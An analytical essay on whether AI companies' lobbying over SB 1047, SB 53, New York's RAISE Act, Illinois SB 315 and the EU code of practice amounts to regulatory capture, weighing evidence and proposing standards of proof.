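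Big companies understand this advantage. Mark Zuckerberg acknowledged in 2018 that more rules might be harder for a small company to follow than for Facebook, according to Reason's *The age of stupid—and self-serving—AI regulation is here!* (2026). Privacy law provides some evidence that he was right. In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022), the economists Janssen, Kesler, Kummer and Waldfogel estimated that the EU's data protection law drove about a third of apps out of Google's store and halved the arrival of new ones. The effect on competition could be large even if no big company wanted it.

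In September 2026 critics made this argument against Anthropic. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which urged the leading developers to slow down together and let outside evaluators into their offices. He also wanted Congress to require transparency and third-party audits. David Sacks, formerly President Trump's AI adviser, accused the companies of trying to form a cartel. He wrote that if they insisted on their own regulatory framework, it would be "just another bid for regulatory capture".

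Erick Erickson's column in The Alpena News, *Against AI regulatory capture* (2026), quotes Sacks and sets out the economic argument most fully. He argues that an audit is a fixed cost, which a large company can absorb but a start-up can't. Legal liability for harm grows with what a product does, so it would cost Anthropic more, and Erickson notes that Amodei's essay doesn't mention product liability. He fears that a federal approval process would shut out start-ups and weaken Meta, whose openly released models he estimates are about four months behind the best closed ones. As a precedent, he cites the Civil Aeronautics Board, which never approved a new major airline in 40 years.

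People with different political views share this suspicion. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, thinks that AI needs regulation but doesn't want to leave the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI. Carney (2026), in *It's not 'regulatory capture' by the AI giants*, objects to the word "capture" because, he argues, big business originated the rules. That is mostly a dispute about words, because Stigler's theory covers rules that an industry originates as well as those it takes over. According to Open Magazine's *AI Safety or Market Control?*, Joe Lonsdale, an Anthropic investor, also warned that the rules Anthropic and OpenAI favour could create an oligopoly. His criticism deserves some attention because the policy might enrich him, though he has other technology interests, including Palantir, which he co-founded.

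The fixed-cost argument is sound, but it applies much less to laws that exempt small companies. Suppose a yearly audit costs $2 million. That is 10% of revenue for a start-up earning $20 million, and 0.004% for a company earning $50 billion. If the audit is required only of companies with revenue above California's $500 million threshold, it can't take more than 0.4% of any company's revenue. The airline comparison is also loose, because the Civil Aeronautics Board could refuse an airline permission to enter the market, while SB 53 gives no official a comparable power over AI developers. The comparison would fit a federal licensing system much better.

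Revenue exemptions do less to address the worry that safety rules would disadvantage open models. Meta can easily afford an audit, but once a company has released a model's weights for anyone to download, it can't recall them or monitor how people use them. A rule that required developers to be able to shut a model down would therefore burden Meta far more than Anthropic, whatever their revenues. It might also hurt exempt start-ups, because many of them build on open models. Such a rule could still be justified if open release is dangerous enough, so the dispute is about the size of the risk, not the cost of compliance.

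Erickson also points out that Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz have invested in Anthropic and fund groups that campaign on AI safety. This is a real conflict of interest, and readers should know about it. But Tallinn co-founded organisations concerned with AI risk years before Anthropic existed, so the investment can't be what first made him worry. Accusations of capture can also be self-interested. Wei and colleagues point out that some of the companies and investors who make them would profit from having no rules.

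### The lawsuit over a slowdown

*Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) describes a suit that four paying chatbot subscribers filed in California on 18 September, hoping to represent subscribers nationwide. They allege that the companies made an illegal agreement, largely on 12 September, when Amodei published his essay and leaders of the other three companies publicly agreed with it. They argue that slower progress would make their subscriptions less valuable. They also cite a statement that senior employees of several companies signed in July, which described "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" and asked for government help.

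The plaintiffs accept that any company may slow down by itself, and that the industry may ask for regulation or an exemption from antitrust law. They object only to an agreement between competitors. Even if they win, they won't have proved regulatory capture, because a private agreement isn't a rule. Amodei's request that the government "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations" is closer to regulatory capture, since a waiver would be a legal privilege the industry had sought for itself. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the companies' request for an exemption a ruse. Sam Altman of OpenAI replied to Amodei that the companies need not wait for an exemption.

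But a slowdown is an odd way to keep out rivals, because if the leaders slow down and Meta doesn't, Meta will close a gap that Erickson estimates at only four months. The leaders would gain commercially if the law forced everyone to slow down, or if they valued the savings from a less intense race more than their lead. If they wanted a barrier, they would therefore press for a compulsory slowdown that also binds outsiders. But so would people who sincerely feared the technology, because a race that Meta continued would still be dangerous.

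The critics also disagree about whom strict rules would help, and they raise two objections that can't both apply to the same rule. Sacks thinks Anthropic wants regulation for its own advantage. Trump, according to Huamani, asked why AI leaders would call for regulation that would drive them "into oblivion and bankruptcy".

### The case that companies mostly loosen rules

Those who think companies work to weaken rules can point to the scale of ordinary lobbying. According to a count by Cheng and Tanglis, cited by Wei and colleagues, the number of lobbyists working on AI in the United States rose by 120% in 2023, and industry hired 85% of them. In the same year, 77% of senior European Commission officials' registered meetings on AI were with the industry. These numbers don't measure what companies lobbied for, and a company could lobby just as hard for rules that keep competitors out. But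 a congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that trade associations generally lobbied against any regulation of general-purpose AI, and the researchers note that many companies that support regulation in public are much less supportive in private.

AI Accountability Lab's *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* found 249 cases that fit patterns of corporate capture in 100 articles published around the final negotiations on the EU AI Act and three international AI summits. This supports the view that industry influence is widespread, but a count of cases in articles can't show how often that influence changed a rule or whether it harmed the public.

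The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, points out in *Recasting regulation as a barrier to innovation* that large parts of the industry fought SB 1047, even though it would have imposed only basic documentation and review on the largest companies, for a narrow class of models. This is good evidence that companies don't welcome strict rules in general. It is weaker evidence against the barrier theory, because a law that burdens only the largest companies doesn't keep competitors out, so an incumbent seeking a barrier would have had no reason to support it.

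Companies can also use safety work to avoid regulation. According to *Anti-Regulatory AI* (Yew and Judge, 2025), a company may adopt a protective technique partly to escape an existing law. For example, it may train on synthetic data, which resembles personal data but might fall outside privacy rules. A company may also use safety research to influence future laws. If developers design the tests for dangerous capabilities and promise to act on the results, they become the recognised authorities on safety, and voluntary standards start to look like an adequate substitute for law.

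As evidence, Yew and Judge quote the companies. During the debate over SB 1047, Amodei wrote that the immaturity of AI testing was "a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early". In 2023 OpenAI told the American government to focus on developing "nascent" evaluation methods. Google told EU officials that the privacy-protecting techniques it wanted the law to encourage would make it difficult to give regulators direct access to datasets.

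Yew and Judge don't claim that these techniques fail to protect people, and the companies' advice may have been correct. Tests for dangerous capabilities were immature in 2024, and an independent expert might well have said the same. But as long as the companies control most of the science, they can keep justifying delay by saying it is too young. Their argument would be more persuasive if they said in advance which results would make them accept a binding requirement. Amodei's support for compulsory audits in 2026 counts against the idea that his earlier caution was only a delaying tactic.

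Companies may also loosen a law and gain from it at the same time. Dickinson cites the California Consumer Privacy Act of 2018, which legislators passed hurriedly to head off a stricter ballot measure. Industry lobbyists helped soften the act, but its remaining duties still weighed more heavily on small firms, which had fewer resources to absorb the cost. Dickinson concedes that the act also expanded users' rights, so by Carpenter and Moss's standard this was probably weak capture.

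### Where the predictions differ

Much of what companies do fits both theories, including heavy lobbying and public praise for regulation. Some observations would separate them.

| What to observe | If large developers want barriers | If large developers want looser rules |
|---|---|---|
| Exemptions for small companies | They oppose them | They accept them, and seek exemptions of their own |
| Fines and inspections | They favour strict enforcement, which they can afford | They press for low fines, vague duties and little checking |
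| Licences to train or release models | They support them | They oppose them |
| Competition after the law passes | Fewer new companies enter | Entry hardly changes |
| Large developers' own conduct | It changes little, because they already comply | It changes little, because the law demands little |

The last row shows why it isn't enough to find that a law has left the leading companies alone. The other rows mostly favour the second theory, at least for the laws now in force. The state laws spare small developers their most expensive duties, and Winshell attributes the late cut in SB 53's maximum fine to industry lobbying. A company trying to use regulation against its rivals would be unlikely to want either. It is too early to say whether fewer developers have entered the market.

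The barrier theory explains proposals better than it explains enacted laws. Amodei has asked Congress for compulsory audits, which a company that wanted only loose rules would not do. Self-interest could explain the request, and so could a sincere fear of AI, but Anthropic's reaction to different terms would help distinguish them. Congress could exempt small developers from the audits, charge large ones in proportion to their revenue, and make developers liable for the harm their models cause. If Anthropic still supported the law, it would be hard to maintain that it mainly wanted to keep out competitors, whereas if it lost interest, Sacks and Erickson would have a much stronger case.

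## How far did industry shape the AI safety laws now in force?

Industry influenced all four laws to different degrees. In California and New York, the bills lost their strictest duties over successive drafts, mostly as technology companies and their trade associations wanted. Illinois kept a duty that the other two states had dropped, and the European Union's rules are still broader than any of the American ones. The dated drafts show when each clause was removed but seldom who removed it, so the evidence for who did comes from letters, interviews and leaks.

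### California tries twice

A late draft of *SB 1047*, State Senator Scott Wiener's 2024 bill in the California Legislature, would have barred developers from making a model publicly available if there was an unreasonable risk that it would cause or materially enable a critical harm. Developers would also have had to be able to shut a model down, and operators of computing clusters would have had to check whether customers meant to train a covered model. A new state board would have issued auditing standards and updated the definition of covered models.

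Wiener made large concessions while the bill was still in the legislature. According to Safe Secure AI's *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, the August 2024 amendments abolished a planned regulator, the Frontier Model Division, and removed the penalty of perjury for false certificates of compliance. Silicon Republic's *California amends AI safety bill after Anthropic suggestions* reports that the attorney general also lost the power to sue over negligent safety practices before a catastrophe, as Anthropic had proposed. Anthropic then gave the bill cautious support, but according to Campus Technology's *Anthropic Announces Cautious Support for New California AI Regulation Legislation* (2024), it still complained that a state agency could set binding requirements for private auditors.

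The audit duty got stricter. Committee amendments described by the California State Assembly would have started audits in 2028, but the late draft started them in January 2026.

Governor Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller ones might prove just as dangerous. He also objected that it applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of large models, and he wanted a law based on evidence of how AI was developing. Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* attributes the veto to industry pressure instead.

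Newsom's first objection doesn't fit well with his decision to sign SB 53 a year later. That law also covers only the largest models, and it exempts developers with lower revenue from most of its duties. His wish for better evidence is easier to believe, because he commissioned experts to study the problem and SB 53 adopted some of their recommendations.

SB 53 was still getting stricter in July 2025. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) describes the bill as it stood before a hearing on 16 July. The bill required developers to report any unauthorised access to a model's weights, whether or not it hurt anyone, and let the attorney general update the definition of a large developer by regulation. The committee then added yearly audits of whether developers followed their own safety protocols, starting in 2030 to give the auditing industry time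 to grow. Bloomberg Law's *California Lawmakers Beef Up AI Safety Bill Over Tech Opposition* (2025) reports that the committee approved the bill by nine votes to none.

Seven weeks later, most of this was gone. A committee that deliberates in secret weakened the bill on 29 August, and by 5 September it had changed in dozens more places, according to Winshell. The bill no longer included the audits or the attorney general's power to update definitions. Theft of a model's weights became reportable only if it led to death or injury. The July draft had no such condition, so the change was probably deliberate.

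It is harder to find out who asked for these changes. Wiener's communications director said they came from discussions involving the governor's office, technology companies, advocacy groups, safety experts and academics. CalMatters' *Require AI to test for 'catastrophic' risk* reports that Encode, an advocacy group and co-sponsor of the bill, said the governor's office had helped shape the final amendments. Wiener said on 17 September that he could not recall many of the details. According to San Francisco Public Press' *California’s New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, a legislative committee disclosed no records of direct communication with Wiener's office, relying on a legal exemption that allowed but did not require it to withhold them.

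In September, the California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade associations, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association, publicly thanked Wiener for recent improvements to the bill but still opposed it unless it changed further, according to the California State Assembly. They called a $1 million fine excessive for what might be a paperwork error. They also asked for a grace period of at least 60 days in which companies could correct a breach, but did not get it.

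The same letter opposed the exemption for developers with revenue below $500 million, a threshold that the July amendments had set at $100 million. It argued that small companies can build dangerous models too. This opposition fits the barrier theory, which predicts that large companies will oppose exemptions to burden their rivals, but there are other possible explanations. Newsom's experts had given the same warning about thresholds based on company size, and a trade association that hopes to stop a bill may also want it to cover more companies so that more of them oppose it. The legislature kept the exemption, so if the associations were trying to build a barrier, they failed.

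Anthropic was the first large AI company to endorse SB 53, according to KQED's *SF’s Anthropic Backs California AI Safety Bill After Newsom Vetoed 1st Attempt* (2025), while OpenAI opposed the bill and argued for a national policy. In its letter of support, Anthropic welcomed disclosure duties in place of the "prescriptive technical mandates" of the previous year's bill. It said SB 53 would formalise what it and many other developers already did, and would remove the temptation to cut back safety programmes in order to compete. San Francisco Public Press (2026) found that Anthropic had spent $200,000 on lobbying to influence the bill. Anthropic's actions are consistent both with sincerely wanting a legal minimum and with wanting a law it could obey at almost no expense.

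Industry opposition probably made it very hard to get a stricter law past Newsom, and Wiener gave up what he thought he had to. The experts' report can explain why SB 53 concentrates on transparency, but not why the audits were dropped, because the report favoured independent assessment and the committee had added the audits to follow it.

### New York cuts its bill twice

New York's RAISE Act shrank first in the legislature and then in negotiations with the governor. The table compares three versions: the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), as introduced in March 2025; the amended *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), which both chambers passed in June; and the replacement that Governor Kathy Hochul signed in March 2026.

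| Clause | Introduced, March 2025 | Passed, June 2025 | Rewritten, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum fine for a first violation | 5% of the developer's training computing costs | $10 million | $1 million |
| Maximum fine for later violations | 15% of those costs | $30 million | $3 million |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 72 hours | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Theft of model weights | Reportable if it shows an increased risk of critical harm | Same | Reportable only if it results in death or injury |
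| Release of a model that poses an unreasonable risk | Forbidden | Forbidden | No ban |
| Yearly outside audit | Required | None | None |
| Special whistleblower protection | Yes, including contractors and unpaid advisers | None | None |

The first stage removed the audits and the whistleblower clause. MultiState's *New York Governor Must Decide Fate of AI Safety Bill* (2025) reports that the audits had raised concerns about cost and effectiveness, and CSIS describes "fierce opposition" to the audit requirement. Alex Bores, the bill's Assembly sponsor, explained that New York's labour law already covered most or all of the conduct addressed by the whistleblower clause.

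The new fines were lower for any developer that had spent more than $200 million on computing for training. For one that had spent $1 billion, the maximum for a first violation fell from $50 million to $10 million. A less conspicuous edit to the rules for safety protocols may have mattered as much. In March a developer's protocol had to be detailed enough for an outsider to "readily ascertain" whether the company had followed it. In June it only had to enable the company or a third party to comply with the act, which is a very weak requirement.

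Hochul's wish to match California cannot explain the missing audits, because the legislature had removed them about six months before she proposed her rewrite. The bill that passed contained neither the audit clause nor the whistleblower clause, though some later accounts get this wrong. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) includes both clauses in the law that Hochul signed in December 2025, and NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) says that New York had initially passed an audit requirement. If the industry got the audits removed, it did so in the spring of 2025, before most of the campaign spending on the bill.

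The changes proposed in the second stage were much larger. A governor of New York can hold a bill for months, then agree to sign it in return for "chapter amendments", changes that the legislature passes the following year. On 9 December 2025 Hochul proposed replacing the entire RAISE Act with the text of SB 53, almost word for word, as Lapowsky first reported in *New York's governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act*. Her proposal would remove the ban on releasing unreasonably risky models and reduce fines to $1 million. It would also give developers 15 days to report most incidents, according to Dayen, who covered the negotiations for The American Prospect.

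Legislators recovered part of what they had lost. They restored the 72-hour deadline and won higher fines for repeat violations and a new office to oversee the law. City & State New York's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025) adds that developers must now describe "in detail" how they handle risks, whereas California requires them to describe only their approach. Hochul signed the original act on 19 December on the understanding that the legislature would replace it.

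### Did Hochul go further than the lobbyists?

Lapowsky's sources said that Governor Hochul's proposal went beyond what Tech:NYC, the local technology lobby, had sought. They said the group had preferred some of the RAISE Act's wording to California's in talks with legislators, but Hochul's text did not reflect this. If they are right, Tech:NYC's lobbying can't fully explain the rewrite.

The claim comes from anonymous sources who disliked the proposal, and Tech:NYC declined to comment. Dayen reports that a Tech:NYC representative had recently said the group wanted the RAISE Act to be more like California's SB 53. Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* reported that AI companies and start-ups had been urging the same change. The reports are compatible, since a lobby can want a bill to be closer to SB 53 without wanting to copy all of it. Other companies may also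 have wanted more than Tech:NYC did, or Hochul may have offered the industry more than it needed.

Hochul may have had other reasons. She negotiates changes to about one bill in seven, more than any of her predecessors, so it wasn't unusual for her to intervene. She may also have wanted one set of rules for companies that operate in both states. That would explain the shared definitions and the identical list of topics for a safety framework, but not the proposed cut in fines, because a company can follow the same procedures in two states even if the fines differ. It also wouldn't explain why New York's final law lacks the whistleblower protections in SB 53, though Bores's point about existing labour law might.

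Fear of federal preemption is a plausible motive for Hochul's proposal. That same week, President Trump said he would sign an order establishing "One Rulebook" for AI, and some people were suggesting SB 53 as the basis for a national standard. If two large states had the same law, it would be harder to dismiss state regulation as a patchwork. Hochul's spokesperson said New York's approach should be a model for the nation. One of Lapowsky's sources feared the opposite effect, that a law meant as a minimum would become the maximum. The size of the fine would make little difference to either effect.

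The June bill also had drafting faults. For example, one category of incident covered a model acting "other than at the request of a user", which is hard to apply to AI agents that take many steps on their own. In her signing memo, Hochul asked for "certain clarifications" of the reporting duties, but legislators can clarify one definition without replacing a whole act.

The change on stolen weights can't have been a correction, because New York copied a gap in California's law that its own legislators had identified and tried to avoid. A spokesman for Andrew Gounardes, the bill's Senate sponsor, told the San Francisco Public Press that legislators had written their clause on stolen weights to close a loophole. Gounardes said that Hochul's office insisted on California's approach and that "we could not get them to see our point of view".

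The June bill covered developers that had spent over $100 million on computing to train frontier models, even if they had no sales. The rewrite applies its main duties only to companies with revenue above $500 million. Google gains nothing from that change, but a start-up that has raised billions from investors and sells very little gains a lot, which may help explain why venture capitalists fought the bill so hard. The change also lowered a barrier to entry, which one would not expect if the largest developers had dictated the rewrite.

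### Illinois keeps the audits

Illinois legislators could copy from both earlier laws, and Davis Wright Tremaine describes all three laws as using the same core template. The table tracks the audit duty through the three states' bills.

| Bill | The audit duty in drafts | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 | Yearly, first from 2028, later from January 2026 | Newsom vetoed the bill |
| California SB 53 | Added in July 2025, to start in 2030 | Removed by early September 2025 |
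| New York RAISE Act | Yearly, from the date the act took effect | Removed before the legislature passed the bill in June 2025 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Yearly | Kept, from January 2028 |

Industry still influenced the Illinois law. The Daily Herald reports that later amendments responded to concerns from Senate Republicans, the advocacy group Secure AI, Anthropic and the state's emergency management agency. The amendments clarified who may carry out an audit, what it should include and how to protect proprietary information. Legislators also postponed the effective date from 2027 to 2028 and specified that the bill gives private citizens no right to sue. The clarifications could make audits work better, while the lack of a private right to sue leaves enforcement entirely to the attorney general. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) lists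 fines of $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. These are the same as New York's.

Illinois also barred its cities and counties from regulating AI. Companies that dislike differing local rules would value that, but the state may equally have wanted to keep control.

The audits may have survived in Illinois because the opposition was divided. According to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, the state faced a fierce technology lobby, but Anthropic and OpenAI were not part of it. Legislators could therefore say that two of the companies they were about to regulate were not fighting the bill. The design was no gentler than California's, since both versions checked whether a developer had followed its own commitments and California's would have started two years later.

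Events may also have helped the Illinois audit duty pass. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted access to its Mythos model because it was unusually good at finding software flaws. CSIS reports that this led even the Trump administration to briefly consider government review of the most capable models before release. Illinois is only one state, and several things changed at once, so we can't tell how much each mattered. But it shows that an audit duty could pass in 2026 despite heavy lobbying, so the removal of audit duties elsewhere was not inevitable.

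### Money in politics

Spending on AI politics in 2025 and 2026 was large compared with the fines at stake. Leading the Future, a super PAC (a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited amounts on elections), received more than $100 million from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and other business leaders. The San Francisco Public Press reports that Meta put $65 million into two other super PACs, which mostly supported candidates in California who were friendly to the industry and opposed AI legislation that Meta considered burdensome.

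Lobbying on a single bill is much cheaper. The American Innovators Network, which Andreessen Horowitz also backs, spent more than $300,000 opposing AI regulation in New York in 2025. Some of this paid for online advertisements and text messages warning that the RAISE Act would destroy jobs. Cutting the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million would save a company that had to pay the maximum $9 million, about thirty times what the network spent.

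The timing of the New York campaign gives reason to suspect that it influenced Hochul. Leading the Future, a super PAC, released an advertisement attacking Bores, who was running for Congress, in the same week that Hochul proposed her rewrite. One of Lapowsky's sources had a "gut reaction" that the super PAC had scared Hochul. The advertisement came too late to have caused her proposal, which was sent that Tuesday, but the group's plan to defeat Bores had been public since November. Hochul's spokesperson said that donations had no effect on government decisions.

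Both sides raised money for Hochul. Ron Conway, an investor who opposed the bill and backed Leading the Future, helped her campaign raise money, as did Tech:NYC. Bores co-hosted an event in October that brought in nearly $250,000 from people who favoured regulation. Some of Dayen's sources suspected that Hochul delayed the bill to collect from both sides. If so, the donations don't explain why she chose one side over the other, unless the industry gave more or she expected it to spend more against her later.

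Public opinion is no better as an explanation, because there is no sign that voters were demanding a weaker law. Polls found 84% of New Yorkers supported the RAISE Act, and 73 of the 79 letters legislators received were in favour, though letter-writers aren't a representative sample.

Industry also lost important contests despite its spending. In 2025 Congress dropped a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, and a later attempt to put one in the annual defence bill failed. The San Francisco Public Press argues that lobbyists then got something almost as good, two similar and lenient laws in the largest Democratic states. Most of the industry also lost in Illinois.

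These defeats don't show that the money had no influence. When Hochul was deciding in December 2025, she faced re-election within a year and nobody knew how the super PACs would perform, so the threat of spending could have swayed her even if the spending itself would have failed.

### Access in Europe

In Europe, the companies relied less on campaign money and more on access, because the AI Act left much of its practical detail to unelected people. The most important document for frontier developers is the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which providers can follow to show that they comply with the Act.

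The European Commission opened the drafting of the code in September 2024 to almost 1,000 participants, including companies, academics and civil society groups. Independent experts chaired the four working groups and wrote the text, and all participants could comment on drafts. But the Commission also invited the providers of general-purpose models to separate workshops with the chairs in each drafting round, on the ground that they would have to follow the code. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that campaign against corporate lobbying, complained in April 2025 that this gave the largest technology companies privileged access while others had far less chance to discuss the text.

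The chairs published drafts in November and December 2024 and in March 2025. The clearest retreat came in the third, which moved large-scale discrimination from the list of systemic risks that every signatory had to assess to a list of risks that companies need only consider. Several members of the European Parliament who had worked on the Act protested. Companies had wanted a shorter list, so their lobbying may well have caused the change. There was also a respectable legal argument for it, because the Act defines systemic risk as specific to the most capable models, and much simpler software can discriminate on a large scale.

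Outside evaluation fared better in Europe than in California or New York. CSIS notes that it was controversial in Europe too, and the AI Act does not require it. The final code nevertheless commits signatories to using qualified independent evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they have searched for evaluators and found none. These exceptions could apply often, especially if few evaluators are qualified. Still, the duty remained even though the companies had more access to the drafters than anyone else.

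The code came out on 10 July 2025, more than two months after its legal deadline and about three weeks before the duties began to apply. Some of the industry remained dissatisfied. Meta refused to sign, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, while OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed all of it. The heads of dozens of European companies had asked for a two-year pause in the Act. The Commission refused, but the EU later postponed the rules for high-risk systems. According to CSIS, the European regime covers more models, more risks and a wider set of harms than any American state law.

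Company influence is easier to see in CEN-CENELEC JTC 21, the joint committee of two European standards organisations that writes the technical standards, mostly for high-risk systems. Its experts generally join through national standards bodies and need an employer willing to pay for their time. Corporate Europe Observatory counted 143 members in January 2025 and found that more than half worked for companies or consultancies, while fewer than one in ten came from civil society. These numbers don't show that the company experts voted together or got the standards they wanted. Many of them know a great deal about how to test AI systems, and the committee would probably write worse standards without them. But a small charity can't easily send someone to years of technical meetings, so some objections may never reach the committee.

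The Commission had asked for the standards by April 2025, and the committee missed that date. Delay helps companies that would rather not comply yet, but it hurts those trying to prepare, some of which complained that they could not design products for standards that did not exist. Such committees work by consensus, and this one had to turn broad legal duties, such as respect for fundamental rights, into tests that an engineer can run. It could easily have missed the deadline even if no company had wanted a delay.

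## How can capture be told apart from persuasion?

Companies that wanted more time gained when Europe's AI standards ran late, but the committee might have been just as late without those companies. Persuasion can also look exactly like capture from outside. If a developer shows officials that a test in a draft rule doesn't work, and the officials drop the test, both the developer and the public gain.

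Some definitions don't distinguish capture from persuasion. Dickinson quotes the economist Ernesto Dal Bó, who described capture as "the process through which special interests affect state intervention in any of its forms". By that definition, any company that persuades a regulator has captured it.

### A standard of proof

Carpenter and Moss, in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, ask for much more. They argue that anyone who alleges capture should state what the public interest required, in a form that others could disprove. The accuser should then show that policy shifted away from the public interest and towards the industry's, and that the industry intended this shift and did enough to plausibly cause an appreciable part of it. The checklist below splits that last requirement, on intent and action, in two.

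| Question | What would help to answer it | What is not enough |
|---|---|---|
| What did the public interest require? | A stated benchmark, such as the purpose of the statute | The fact that the rule suits the industry |
| Did the rule move away from that? | A comparison of the rule with the benchmark | A comparison with an earlier draft |
| Did the industry knowingly push for the move? | Letters, proposed wording, accounts from people who were present | A motive |
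| Did the push cause it? | Signs that officials would otherwise have chosen differently | The industry getting what it asked for |

Capture can happen whether officials take a bribe, give in to a threat or sincerely come to agree with a company. It differs from harmless persuasion in the rule that results and in what the company knew. A company that talks officials out of a test has captured them if it knows the test is useful, but not if the test is useless. If the company sincerely but wrongly believed the test was useless, there is no capture, because Carpenter and Moss require the industry to act "knowingly", and the result is closer to a technical error.

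The fact that a rule benefits an industry is poor evidence of capture, because almost any rule benefits someone. The economist Roger Noll, whom Carpenter and Moss quote, pointed out that regulation always redistributes income, so a search for winners is "virtually certain to succeed". In 1992 the economist W. Kip Viscusi noted that once large textile firms had complied with the American limits on cotton dust, they no longer wanted to change them. He presumed that they valued the cost of compliance as a barrier to newcomers. He may be right, but the rule could also have lasted because the public supported it or because American rules are hard to change.

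Even a damaging document may prove less than it seems. In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became attorney general, advised a railway president not to seek repeal of the law that created a federal railway commission. Olney expected the commission to come to share "the business and railroad view of things". Scholars have quoted the letter for decades as evidence of capture, but it records only a prediction by one man with a stake in the matter.

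Carpenter's *Detecting and Measuring Capture* (2013) lists some innocent explanations for a rule that matches an industry's wishes. Officials may be representing people who work in the industry, or the industry and the public may want the same rule.

Critics can fairly object that few real cases would meet this standard. Carpenter and Moss concede that it may miss some, though they think false accusations are currently the bigger problem. They name the Civil Aeronautics Board, the airline regulator that Erickson cited against Anthropic, as probably the closest American case, but even there they find it hard to prove that airlines caused the policy. A legislature doesn't need this much proof to take precautions, however. It can forbid officials to own shares in the companies they regulate without showing that anyone's shares changed a decision.

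The public interest is the hardest part to define. In a post republished by ProMarket, Carpenter suggests using the intent of the statute as a benchmark. This works fairly well for agencies, since one can check whether an agency did what the legislature told it to do. It doesn't work when the complaint is about the statute itself. If lobbyists had weakened a law before it passed, an agency that enforced the weak version would look free of capture. An allegation about SB 53 or the RAISE Act therefore needs another benchmark, such as the advice of independent experts, and people will disagree about which experts to trust.

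### Testing one allegation

Europe's code of practice for general-purpose AI models is a test case. In a study for the AI Accountability Lab, Abeba Birhane and colleagues repeat critics' charge that the code was "diluted at each stage until protections for human rights were made optional". The third draft did move large-scale discrimination to a list of risks that companies need only consider.

The AI Act can serve as the benchmark, but it supports both sides. Its stated purpose includes a high level of protection for fundamental rights, which favours the critics. Its narrow definition of systemic risk gave the drafters a legal argument for the change. The draft was clearly weaker than its predecessor, but whether it departed from what the Act required is arguable.

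Companies wanted a shorter list and had separate workshops with the drafters, so they had a motive and an opportunity. Whether they caused the change is less clear, since the independent chairs who wrote the code could have found the legal argument convincing on their own. A dated note showing that the chairs had rejected that argument before companies pressed them on it would make the charge of capture much stronger. Without something like that, capture is only a reasonable suspicion.

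### Meetings, careers and interviews

Lobbying and meeting records show who had access and how much they spent. Public Citizen's *Regulation’s Rallying Cry* (2023) cites many studies that found corporations have far more meetings with the officials writing a rule than public interest groups do. This is a good reason to worry about what officials are not hearing. But the records don't show what anyone said or whether the officials changed their minds, and they leave out conversations that nobody has to register. An agency that must understand a new technology would probably meet its makers often even if it ignored most of their advice.

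Career moves are similarly suggestive but incomplete evidence of capture. Carpenter and Moss mention an American telecommunications commissioner who cast pivotal votes in several decisions that favoured the industry, then took a senior job at a regulated company just over a year later. In AI, Birhane and colleagues cite Cédric O, a former French minister for digital affairs who became a shareholder in and adviser to the developer Mistral. An official might have softened a decision in the hope of such a job, or might have held the same views all along and been hired for them. One way to tell is to compare the official's decisions with their earlier record and with the decisions of colleagues who never joined the industry. Even if the official's votes did change, investigators would still need to determine whether the change harmed the public.

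Interviews are one of the few ways to learn about intent. Someone who was in the room may know that a clause disappeared because a company threatened to leave the state. But people forget, protect themselves and exaggerate their own importance, and anonymous sources are hard to check. Wei and colleagues' interviews recorded specialists' beliefs about industry influence but didn't trace any one decision. Documents written at the time are usually better evidence, but outsiders may not be able to get them. Carpenter therefore sees promise in a proposal by Senator Sheldon Whitehouse to have inspectors general, the internal watchdogs of American agencies, investigate capture. They have the powers to trace industry influence within an agency, though Carpenter worries that they are already too busy.

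### Counting capture in the news

Birhane and colleagues tried to measure the patterns of capture that journalists report. Seven experts met weekly for more than ten months and drew up a list of 27 mechanisms in five groups, including lobbying, private meetings, disregard of existing laws and "hyping technologies". Two researchers then separately read the same 100 news articles and marked the mechanisms they saw. After settling their disagreements by discussion, they had 249 instances.

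The researchers selected 75 of the 100 articles from Reuters coverage around four events: the final negotiations on the EU AI Act and the summits in Britain, South Korea and France. They drew the other 25 at random from a collection of articles chosen for being about capture, which experts had shared in a private forum. The lab's own summary and the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how ‘Big AI’ influences AI laws and oversight* nevertheless describe all 100 as published around the four events.

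The forum articles contained an average of 3.2 instances each, and the Reuters articles 2.3. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the forum articles but only 3% of the Reuters ones, and officials moving to or from industry appeared in 24% and 5% respectively. Depending on which set they read, readers might conclude that lobbying was the industry's main tactic or that it hardly happened. Neither conclusion would be safe, because private meetings that no journalist hears about can't appear in either set.

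The researchers sampled articles from periods around summits and final negotiations, when politicians and executives talk most about regulation, and did not include quieter months for comparison. All three periods ended before California or New York had enacted a frontier AI law. The number of mechanisms per article rose from about two in the first two periods to about three in early 2025. Capture may have become more common, or reporters may have had different stories to cover after a change of American president.

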